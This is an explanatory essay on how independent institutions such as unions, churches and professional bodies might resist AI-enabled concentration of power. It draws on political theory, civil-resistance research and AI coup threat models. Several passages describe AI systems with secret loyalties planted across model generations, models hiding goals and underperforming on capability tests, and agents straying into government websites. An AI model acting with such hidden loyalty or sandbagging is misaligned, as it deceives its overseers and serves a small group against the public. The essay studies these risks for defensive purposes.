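# Independent institutions that resist AI-enabled concentration of power

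## What independent institutions are, and how AI could concentrate power

An independent institution is a lasting organisation outside the state and the dominant firms that can decide, speak and act against their wishes. Churches, medical associations, trade unions, universities, auditors and the committees that write technical standards can all be independent institutions, but many are not. Political thinkers have valued such bodies since at least the eighteenth century because they thought scattered individuals could do little to resist a ruler. Artificial intelligence has made the subject urgent again. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers, a small group could gain lasting control over decisions that affect everyone else (power concentration) without persuading many people to help.

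A tenants' association in a block of flats with one landlord can illustrate the other terms. The association keeps its own bank account, elects its own chair and can ask tenants to withhold rent, so it is a small independent institution. Its source of authority, meaning whatever makes people heed it, is membership. The landlord listens to the chair because forty households support her. (Other bodies rely on doctrine, expertise, law or a record of being right.) If the landlord offers the chair a free parking space and a seat on the building committee, he is attempting co-optation, which means winning a body over with money, posts, access or recognition rather than force. If a year later the association spends its meetings explaining to tenants why the rent had to go up, the landlord has achieved capture, which means that a body that should check him has come to serve his interests. Co-optation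 doesn't always lead to capture, since the chair may take the parking space and keep complaining, and a landlord can also capture an association by threatening evictions. Durability is how long a body keeps both its existence and its purpose under pressure. An association that still meets every month, but only to plan social events, has kept its existence but lost its purpose.

The same distinctions matter for whole countries. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article on AI and authoritarian rule, reports that autocratic governments in Egypt had repressed and co-opted civil society groups, which then would not or could not push for democracy. In Tunisia, the General Labour Union had stayed autonomous, and it pressed the new regime to become democratic. The two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove much about causes, but it illustrates how a country's chance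 of becoming democratic could depend on independent groups.

### The older idea

Montesquieu observed in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that people with power tend to push it as far as it will go, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". His best-known application of this idea is the separation of legislature, executive and courts. In monarchies, he also saw a check in the "intermediate" powers through which a king's authority had to flow, above all the nobility, but also the clergy and the cities. He wrote that a monarchy that abolishes their privileges will turn into either a popular state or a despotism. He didn't think these bodies were especially good, but a body can be a useful check while being wrong about a lot of other things. He called the power of the church dangerous in a republic, for example, but valued it in Spain and Portugal because nothing else there stood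 in the way of arbitrary rule.

Writing about the United States in the nineteenth century, Tocqueville asked in *Democracy in America* what could restrain government in a society without nobles. He thought nobles had been able to do so because they carried out part of the administration themselves and owed their position to birth, so the government could not "make or unmake them in an instant". Democratic citizens, each of them weak, would have to build a substitute by forming associations, whether for politics, trade, science or literature. A government can't get rid of an association at will, or oppress it "without remonstrance". Tocqueville also feared a loop in which government takes over what associations used to do, people lose the habit of combining, and they then need the government for still more. He feared this would end in a mild, "tutelary" power, rather than a bloodthirsty tyrant,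 that meets everyone's needs and that the voters themselves have chosen.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith proposed a theory of how such checks arise in a 1952 chapter, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith 2001). Economists had expected a firm's competitors to restrain it, but Galbraith focused on the people who sell to the firm or buy from it, and called their restraint "countervailing power". As late as the early 1920s, American steel companies ran a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith argued that the companies' own power, more than any organiser's talent, brought the steelworkers' union into being. Large retail chains developed in response to large manufacturers in much the same way. The theory is appealing because the check arises on its own, since power on one side of a market gives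 the other side a reason to organise and some gains to share.

Galbraith acknowledged that this check doesn't always develop. House builders, for example, stayed too small to bargain with their suppliers. Strong demand weakens the check, because a seller with a queue of customers can ignore any one of them. People also need some minimum opportunity and capacity to organise. Decades later, he conceded that he had perhaps carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme". *Galbraith and Economic Power* recounts that in other books he looked for restraint from the scientists and educated managers inside large firms, and from government.

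All of this rests on the fact that the powerful need other people. A steel company needs workers, and a king needs others to govern his provinces. Tocqueville comes closest to saying this explicitly. He wrote that no earlier sovereign had tried to run every part of a great empire without intermediaries, and that anyone who had tried would have failed because they lacked information and a good enough administrative system. AI might remove both obstacles.

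### How AI could concentrate power

Two texts describe how AI could concentrate power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, lists the problems Longview would pay people to work on. The two overlap heavily but categorize the mechanisms a little differently.

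**Coalition substitution** means replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler or executive needs with AI systems that do not refuse. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and a workforce, and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, points out that company leaders also need the support of boards and senior executives. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Every one of those people can object, resign, work slowly or call a journalist. A EuroSafeAI researcher's map of the field, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, draws on academic literature to describe coups as coordination games, in which plotters need many others to go along. Loyal AI agents would let a plotter act without winning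 those people over. The plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of it.

Forethought doesn't expect that, by default, a democracy would build robot soldiers that obey one person. It predicts real pressure for military and government systems to follow the law, but that pressure could fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots follow the commander's orders sounds reasonable. Developers might then train the robots to follow both the law and the commander, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. A war scare would leave even less time to debate the issue. Even if everyone means well, the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. A human officer can make that judgment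 during the crisis, but somebody has to settle in advance how a machine will make it, and the people best placed to do so may be the ones whose orders the machine should be able to refuse.

**Exclusive access** means that only a few people can use the strongest AI systems. The number of projects with such systems can shrink as training costs rise, as governments pull development into one national programme, or as one project automates its own research and leaves the others behind. Access can also narrow within a project. Today many researchers need the best models to do their jobs. Once AI does the research, that reason for sharing disappears, and a chief executive or senior official could reserve unrestricted use for themselves on grounds of security or productivity. That person would have an advantage in weapons design, hacking, legal strategy and persuasion, and outsiders might not know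 about it.

**Singular loyalty** means that a model serves one person or small group ahead of the law and everyone else. The loyalty can be overt, like that of the robots that obey the commander, or secret, so that the system's users don't know about it. Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could spread. An executive first replaces human engineers with openly obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which builds it into the generation after that. Eventually an army or a ministry buys a later model with the same loyalty, tests it and finds nothing wrong. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide their goals until they can act on them. As of April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, but it is unclear whether detection will keep up. An auditor with weaker AI than the developer,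 or without access to the training data, starts at a disadvantage.

These mechanisms reinforce each other. Exclusive access makes it easier to plant a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model can then do its best work for its principal while underperforming for everyone else, including on tests meant to reveal what it can do. Forethought adds that the whole argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

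The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its operators intend. The number is rough because it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

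### The slower routes

Power can concentrate without a coup. 80,000 Hours adds two gradual processes that could concentrate it, and reports that the experts it spoke to disagree about which matters most.

One way AI could concentrate power is through wealth. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and sometimes revolt. If a handful of AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken, even if elections continued. Money would also buy more than it does now. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that a billionaire who wants a lot of work done today has to find people with the right skills, get them to agree and make them cooperate, and that organisations stop getting more efficient beyond a certain size. With AI workers, more money would buy more copies, at least until computer chips ran out. Michael Barr, a governor of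 the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that a small number of AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the gains from AI, as The Tribune reported in *AI's biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power* (2026).

The other process limits or distorts the information people have. People who would lose from power concentration can resist it only if they notice it, which is harder when companies and governments are secretive or events move quickly. AI advisers might slant their advice toward the firms that built them, whether by design or because nobody checked, and well-resourced actors could run persuasion campaigns aimed at individual legislators. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied part of the problem and acknowledges that human defences against persuasion may be quite good.

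In Hadshar's illustration of the combined result, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. This closely resembles Tocqueville's tutelary state, except that the guardian is no longer the government voters think they chose.

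### Why the check has to stand outside

Most of the checks people rely on are inside the organisations that AI would automate. The official who resigns works for the ministry, the engineer who leaks a memo works for the company, and the scientists and managers in whom Galbraith once put his hopes are employees too. Longview Philanthropy warns that a government that uses AI agents to carry out its functions may lose the limits that come from individuals who object, resign or blow the whistle. Societies inherited those limits rather than designing them, as the EuroSafeAI map observes, and could lose them without ever voting on it. Hadshar, quoted by her interviewer Qureshi, doubts that formal checks and balances that evolved over centuries for human speeds will simply carry over to AI speeds.

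Powerful actors can't replace or automate an outside body whose members they don't employ. A ministry can't replace the bishops, for example, and an AI company can't automate the medical association. Whether anyone needs to listen to such a body depends on its leverage, meaning what it can withhold, block, reveal or confer that a powerful actor cares about. Bodies whose leverage came mostly from labour stand to lose much of it.

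An institution can be formally separate from AI companies and still depend on them. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, note that universities increasingly rely on private gatekeepers for frontier models, computing power and important datasets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) goes further. It argues that civil society should build the alternative to the companies' rules, and it rules out universities as well as the industry because the industry increasingly funds them. Ruling out every university seems too sweeping, but the article is right to consider who funds them.

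Evidence available by late 2026 gives the argument some support. A few companies dominate the supply of AI: in the first quarter of the year Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' usage of language models through programming interfaces. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are already causing trouble for governments. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the capital markets. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) discusses this alongside a "morally binding" commitment that the heads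 of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Görgen is a critic of the deal, but the arrangement he describes is a fair example of a check that is not independent of the companies it covers.

### Doubts, and what can be said back

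Power may stay dispersed without any intervention. It is fairly dispersed now, in that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why this could last. Abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling. AI that improves AI may yield only a modest speed-up, so that laggards catch up. Voters, the press and civil society will fight to keep their power if they can see what is happening. And people who want to seize power may not trust their own AI systems. The incidents of 2026, in which an agent strayed into the wrong government's website, give them some reason for distrust. But this protection weakens as developers get better at making AI do what its operators want, because that also makes AI more useful to an operator with bad intentions.

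The usual reason for optimism is competition between developers. It would help against exclusive access, because rivals with similar models can keep each other in check, but it does much less about coalition substitution. The EuroSafeAI map argues that automation shifts power from labour to the owners of capital however many AI companies there are, and that openly downloadable models still run on hardware from a few suppliers. By Galbraith's distinction, competition restrains sellers on behalf of their customers. Here the customer may be a president who wants to use AI to staff a ministry that never refuses orders, and competition between suppliers would lower the price.

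Resistance could also make things worse. 80,000 Hours worries that publicising the routes to power could prompt people to try them, and that some people who suspect others of planning a power grab will try to seize power first. Measures against one actor can also strengthen another, as when oversight that restrains companies gives officials new tools. This is a serious problem if nonplus is even roughly right that heads of government figure in most of the risk, and that the risk from companies is small because governments can stop them. Strengthening the state against companies may then reduce the smaller risk and increase the larger one. 80,000 Hours replies that some kinds of work are hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits of the goals models have learned, and that less combative language helps. Strengthening independent institutions is also a partial answer, since it gives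 power to neither companies nor the state, but anyone who captures a respected watchdog also gains the respect it commands.

Some people would welcome a degree of concentration, because a single developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. And if fewer people had access to dangerous technology, there would be fewer chances to build a bioweapon. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously and doesn't claim to know whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Its best reply is that a contest for total control raises the stakes, and contenders who fear losing everything will take risks they would otherwise avoid.

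Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, probably stands to lose if one small group wins. This is a reason to doubt the fatalist view that the forces concentrating power are too strong to stop, but it is only partly reassuring, because people who share an interest don't automatically organise around it. Tocqueville described people who want to combine but "cannot see, and know not where to find, one another". His remedy was newspapers and associations, which take time to build.

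## How to work out what leverage is left when AI can do the work

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied how unarmed movements bring down governments, based his theory of power on rulers' need for other people. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six things that rulers must draw from the societies they govern: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to command), the number of people who cooperate, their skills, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish). Even punishment requires cooperation, because a ruler needs willing police to carry it out.

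According to Sharp, disobedience is more effective against a ruler when more people disobey, more institutions join them, and the ruler depends on them more. AI may not much change people's willingness to disobey, but it could sharply reduce the ruler's dependence on them. Sharp also observed that the more closely rulers try to control people's lives, the more helpers they need, but this may stop being true with AI. He thought independent organisations were essential because without them a ruler can deal with subjects one by one.

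Later researchers call the groups that keep a regime in power its "pillars of support". They include the army, the police, business leaders, state media and civil servants. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth gives an example from Serbia in the talk *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth 2025). When Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election in 2000, commanders ordered police to fire on unarmed demonstrators, and the police pretended not to hear. Activists heard the order on stolen walkie-talkies, saw that nobody was carrying it out, and realised they had won.

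In a sympathetic 1989 review essay, Brian Martin objected that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects leaves out the structures that determine whether people can withdraw their support. For instance, an employer can often replace workers who walk out, and nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates. Martin included technology among these structures because a community that can feed and shelter itself can resist more easily than one that relies on outside supplies. AI makes his objection more serious when it can do the work that people refuse to do.

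### The evidence on refusal

In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated goal within two years of ending. By that standard, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

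Stephan and Chenoweth's results on soldiers and police are more relevant to leverage. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, those with large-scale defections from the security forces were over four times as likely to succeed. That doesn't prove that defections cause success, since soldiers may also abandon a regime because it is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections but found no significant effect. They also found mass defections in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the others, they suggest, civil servants or other civilians may have switched sides instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe.

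Refusal has been working less often. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the data to 2019 and put the overall success rates at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. Since 2010, however, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded. Movements had become smaller, with average peak participation down from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. They also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes, which disrupt a regime more. In the 2025 talk, Chenoweth put more weight on what autocrats had learned. They now teach recruits that friendly protesters are foreign agents, pay off their inner circle in advance, split the security forces so that one unit's defection doesn't spread, and purge anyone they suspect.

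A popular rule of thumb from this research is that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 failed although over 6% of the population took part, and most successful movements never reached 3.5%.

Critics have also challenged the main comparison. Chenoweth and Stephan expanded their article into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in 2011. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), Dworschak reran the book's eight main regressions and got the same coefficients. In three of them, however, the book had marked the effect of nonviolence as highly significant when only the combination of nonviolence and the number of participants was. Dworschak also argued that the data probably miss failed nonviolent campaigns,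 because a small peaceful movement that a government crushes early rarely makes the news. An earlier scholar had listed thirteen South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) went further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reporting that the book had misstated some results and that its findings did not hold up under modest changes to the statistical models. They conclude that the data don't support a strong, unconditional advantage for nonviolence, not that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. According to Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, they posted a working paper in August whose title calls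 the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong".

This dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Sharp's claim that rulers depend on cooperation could be true either way. But neither 53% nor 51% is a sound estimate of the odds that refusal will work, least of all against a government with AI.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Various commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Within hours, legislators voted to end martial law. The refusals and the vote probably helped each other. Legislators could not have voted if soldiers had cleared the chamber, and after the vote, any officer who held back clearly had the law on his side. A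 president with obedient machines to do the same work would not have needed those officers' cooperation.

### A simple model of refusal

Suppose 1,000 officials in a ministry process 1,000 files a day, and a president needs at least 800 files a day to carry out an unlawful policy. Call the share of the work that AI does *a*, and the share of the remaining officials who refuse *r*. As a fraction of normal, output is then

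output = 1 − *r*(1 − *a*).

If the president needs a fraction *q* of normal output, refusal starts to bite when *r* reaches (1 − *q*)/(1 − *a*). With *q* at 80%, the numbers are:

| Work automated (*a*) | Officials left | Share who must refuse (*r*) | Number who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 50% | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| 80% | 200 | 100% | 200 |

The number of refusers needed stays at 200 throughout, but the pool they come from shrinks. Organisers who once needed one official in five now need every official who is left, and the president has had the chance to choose who stays. (Strictly, 200 refusers bring output down to exactly what he needs, so stopping him takes 201, and at 80% automation only 200 officials are left.) Beyond that point, no strike by the officials can stop the policy, however united they are.

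In the model, the AI keeps working when people walk out, and nobody replaces them. If the ministry can run more copies of its software, refusal is even weaker than the table shows. If the software breaks down without skilled staff, refusal is stronger. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on what gives citizens power over governments, points out that even autonomous armed forces will need supply chains, maintenance and organisation.

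The value of *q* matters just as much, and in a coup it can be very low. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast that a plotter could succeed with 10% of forces secretly loyal to him if the other 90% do nothing in response to a constitutional crisis. If *q* is 10%, stopping the coup requires 90% of an all-human force to refuse. Once machines that obey the plotter make up a tenth of the force, refusal isn't enough even if every human refuses, and they would have to actively oppose him.

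### When every step is essential

The ministry's files were interchangeable, so a computer could make up for a missing clerk. In other work, every step has to happen. Suppose a government wants to arrest 100 people a day. Software chooses and finds the people, assigns the cells and schedules the transport, but the law requires a magistrate to sign each warrant. Twenty magistrates each sign five a day. If four refuse and the others don't take on their work, arrests fall to 80 a day. If all twenty refuse, the government can't lawfully arrest anyone, even though it has automated almost all of the work.

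The magistrates keep this full veto until software can sign warrants, and then they lose all of it at once. The ministry's officials lost leverage gradually as automation spread, which gave them some warning. People who do the last step that still needs a human might see no reason to hurry, because their power hasn't yet shrunk.

Most real work falls between these two cases. Anyone assessing an institution should ask whether a powerful actor could skip the step its members perform, who else could do it, and what prevents AI from doing it. If the only obstacle is technical difficulty, the next model may remove it. A legal obstacle lasts as long as the law is in force and people are willing to obey it. A small group with a veto is also a tempting target, since twenty magistrates are much easier to bribe, threaten or replace than a thousand officials. Davidson describes elected leaders who gradually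 take over a state by filling its courts and legislature with loyalists, which leaves them no need to replace judges with AI.

### Eight forms of leverage

**Labour** is the form of leverage most exposed to AI. A strike works by imposing economic losses, so it has little force if production barely falls. In Sudan in 2019, powerful unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime, and Chenoweth counts this among the defections that can bring a government down. Unions and associations will keep this power only where their members do work that AI can't do or isn't legally allowed to do.

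**Legal standing**, the right to bring a case or make an appeal, doesn't depend on anyone's labour, but it gives people leverage only if the powerful actor obeys the courts. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after a solo protest in 2019. In 2023 he won a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights that mass facial recognition without strict safeguards violates privacy, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court. The ruling set a precedent for the countries that still recognise it but was little help to protesters in Moscow.

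**Licences and signatures** give a profession the same kind of veto that magistrates have. A policy may need a doctor's certificate, an engineer's approval or an auditor's opinion before it can go ahead. AI may be able to do all the work behind the signature, but the law would still require the signature. The signature could become a formality, though. A doctor who signs 400 AI-written certificates a day can legally refuse any of them, but has no time to check whether there is a reason to.

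**Trusted facts** are more resilient, because AI can also help the people doing the checking. Chenoweth describes a group that trained software on camera footage from Russian polling stations in 2018 and identified hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing. A few years earlier, nobody could have watched that much video. But the group needed access to the footage, and Forethought expects outside monitoring to be hardest in classified work, where it may matter most.

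**Money and property** let an institution pay its own staff, print its own material and meet in its own building. Owners can also use their economic influence, as many white business owners in South Africa did when they publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. A building is just as useful when AI does the work, but economic influence may be less useful, because a boycott by ordinary customers does less damage to a company that sells mostly to governments and other AI companies.

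**Presence abroad** means having members, branches or allies that a government can't easily reach. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, campaigns facing a violent crackdown were more than three times as likely to succeed if they had open support from a foreign state, while international sanctions made no difference. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth warns against relying on foreign governments because they are fickle, and finds that mass participation and defections at home have mattered much more. A branch abroad may be most useful for keeping records and speaking when colleagues at home can't.

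**Technical keys** are the newest form of leverage. A key-holder has to approve an action before a system will carry it out. Forethought proposes requiring approval from several parties for autonomous weapons. If one of those parties were an independent institution, it would have a veto that automation doesn't weaken, because the veto doesn't depend on the institution's labor. The weakness is that whoever controls the hardware and the code may be able to remove the approval requirement.

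**Legitimacy** is the power to make an actor's conduct look rightful or wrongful. Churches, universities and professional bodies tend to have more of it than of any other form of leverage. It is also the form that depends most on the others.

| Form of leverage | How far it survives automation | How an actor gets round it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Badly, except in essential steps | Automates the work or hires replacements | Which tasks only the members can do, and for how long |
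| Legal standing | Well, while the actor obeys courts | Ignores rulings, replaces judges, leaves treaties | Whether the actor has lost a case recently and complied |
| Licences and signatures | Well, while the law requires a human | Changes the law or finds a compliant signatory | Who can repeal the rule, and who can dismiss the signatory |
| Trusted facts | Fairly well | Cuts off data, floods the public with fakes | Whether the body has its own source of data |
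| Money and property | Property well, economic weight less so | Freezes accounts, seizes buildings | How long the body could run with its accounts frozen |
| Presence abroad | Well, while the actor wants something from other countries | Cuts ties, shuts down the internet | Which foreign allies would act, and how |
| Technical keys | Very well, if the system can't run without them | Removes the lock, coerces the holders | Who controls the code, and where the holders live |
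| Legitimacy | Only as far as other people's leverage survives | Ignores it, or sets up a rival body | Who would act on the body's word |

### Whether legitimacy is enough

Sharp put authority first on his list and thought that losing it starts the collapse of a ruler's power. When people stop believing that the ruler has a right to command, they stop cooperating, and he runs short of workers, taxes and police. If machines supply all of these, he no longer runs short when people stop cooperating. Legitimacy alone can't restrain an actor who needs nobody, unless he cares what people think of him, and an institution can't plan on that.

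Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through society. The soldiers needed everyone else to keep the country running, but Davidson adds that powerful AI might have let them replace the people who refused to cooperate. Iran's regime didn't need advanced AI to survive the protests of January 2026. It had lost the consent of a large part of the population but still had enough men willing to shoot protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the protests, the largest since 1979. They report that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

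Legitimacy can give an institution a lot of leverage while people still have something to withhold. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as attempts to convince every unit that all the others have already joined. That is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have won. They may also gather the generals, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the claim becomes more believable. A trusted body could weaken the claim by announcing within the hour that the army has not joined, because each officer would learn that others have doubts too. The announcement would matter because officers could act on it. An institution that has legitimacy but little other leverage therefore has good reason to use some of that legitimacy to gain legal powers, property or keys while governments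 still need its approval.

### What could replace human refusal

Even a ruler with an automated army has partners, and they can fall out. Sharp noted that punishment alone can't hold a ruling group together, which leaves it open to outside influence. A ruler's dependence on partners may be the most durable kind, since somebody has to own the chips, run the power stations and command the robots. But a smaller coalition is cheaper to pay off and easier to watch, and autocrats already do both. Independent institutions can't split the ruling group, though they might make it safer for a wavering insider to leave.

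Another option is for the law to require humans at the most important steps, so that the magistrates keep their veto even when software could do their job. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command and requiring approval from several parties. These rules need a firm legal basis. The United States governs autonomous weapons only through a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. Forethought thinks Congress could put stronger rules into the defence and intelligence bills it must pass each year. Requiring humans slows decisions, and Forethought accepts that the safeguards achieve little if a democracy then loses to a foreign rival. Officials will feel the same pressure to move faster in every office where work has to wait for a person.

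The mistakes of automated repression may also protect people. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people to find ten real opponents. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand people flagged is a real opponent. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but also miss more real opponents. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people colour-coded health passes that wrongly confined some of them, and officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Public anger grew until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and Beijing dropped most of its restrictions the next month.

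Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", which is too strong. At 99.99% accuracy the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, and a second check could clear many of them. Their better argument is that the data may never be good enough, because people change their behaviour to avoid detection and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. But false arrests hurt a regime by angering people it needs, so a ruler who needs nobody can tolerate many of them. In Iran, cameras failed to stop women from defying the dress code and the regime fell back on human force, so as of January 2026 it still depended on people.

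AI systems that refuse orders are the most direct substitute for soldiers who refuse them. Under a proposal called **law-following AI**, developers would train government systems to obey the law rather than just the instructions of whoever is in charge. In the model, let *s* be the share of the automated work that AI systems decline to do. Output becomes 1 − *r*(1 − *a*) − *sa*. In a fully automated ministry, refusal by AI systems would start to matter at *s* = 20%, the same threshold that applied to refusal by officials before automation.

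However, copies of one AI model will tend to respond to an order in the same way, whereas some human officials will refuse an order that others accept. So *s* will often be close to either 0 or 1. That could make law-following AI a much stronger check than any civil service, or no check at all, depending on choices a few developers made months earlier. Using models from several developers would restore some variation in how they respond.

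Forethought lists open questions about the proposal, including which laws the systems should follow, how they should judge whether an action is likely to break one, and when the law should require such systems. A narrower rule would only forbid AI to help undermine the constitutional order, though Forethought admits that this is also hard to assess. Neither version does much about a leader who changes the law first. Davidson describes leaders who do this, using loyal legislators to centralise power step by step, and a system that faithfully follows the law would follow the new laws too.

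Refusing to take part in a coup may also not be enough to stop it. In Davidson's example, 10% of the forces can win because the other 90% stand aside, and a law-abiding machine that stops working in a crisis is standing aside. But giving machines the authority to resist a suspected coup would be dangerous too, since a mistaken or manipulated system could start one. It is safer to make sure that no part of the force is secretly loyal to anyone, which requires someone other than the commander to test all of it.

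## How to test whether an institution is independent

A medical association can have a legal veto over a policy and never use it, because the health minister chose its president. After working out what leverage a body has, an assessor needs to know whether its leaders are free to use it. Seven questions cover most of this:

1. Who appoints and removes the leaders?
2. Who pays?
3. Who can dissolve, license or tax the body?
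4. Where are its assets and records?
5. What binds its members to it?
6. Can it change its purpose, and can anyone else?
7. Has it ever defied its patron?

The questions run roughly from quickest to slowest to answer. The early ones can be answered in an afternoon from the body's charter and accounts, while the last may take weeks of reading old newspapers and talking to former staff. The patron is whichever powerful actor the body depends on most, and there may be more than one. A university institute could be quite independent of the government but not at all independent of the AI company that supplies its computers, so it's worth going through the list once for each actor.

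### Leaders

*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, is the classic study of how outsiders get inside an organisation's leadership. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in a poor part of the American South. To win local support, it handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means taking outsiders into an organisation's policy-making to head off a threat. The agency won support, but the colleges' allies inside it then turned it against other federal farm programmes, including one for poor farmers, and got it to abandon a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

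The president still appointed the agency's directors, so on paper nothing had changed. Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders get a seat and a share of the blame but no power, from informal co-optation, in which they get power without a seat. The local farmers' committees were co-opted formally and the colleges informally, so someone who read only the list of members would have thought the committees held the power. The test of any seat that a government or company offers to a union or a church is whether an objection from the person in it has ever changed a decision.

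The formal rules on appointment and dismissal still matter. Suppose a council has nine members on three-year terms, three terms end each year, and the president fills every vacancy. He will have chosen a third of the council after one year and a majority after two. If he can also dismiss members at will, he can influence the council immediately, because its members know he can remove them. If the council elects its own members instead, the president can't fill it with his choices, but whoever picked the first members will have influence for a long time.

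### Money

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. The pressure is greater when the resource is vital, when the supplier is free to withhold it and when nobody else supplies it.

Take two invented charities that test AI systems. Each costs 12 million a year to run and has 3.6 million in reserve. The first gets 60% of its income from one funder and 20% from each of two others. The second has twenty funders who give 5% each. Economists measure concentration in markets with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and it works for funders too. Write each share as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

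first charity: 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

second charity: 20 × 0.05² = 0.05

A body with a single funder would score 1. The index doesn't measure how long a body could keep operating after losing a funder, which has to be calculated from its reserve. If the first charity loses its main funder, it loses 7.2 million a year, or 0.6 million a month, so its reserve of 3.6 million lasts six months. The second charity loses only 0.6 million a year when a funder leaves, so the same reserve lasts six years.

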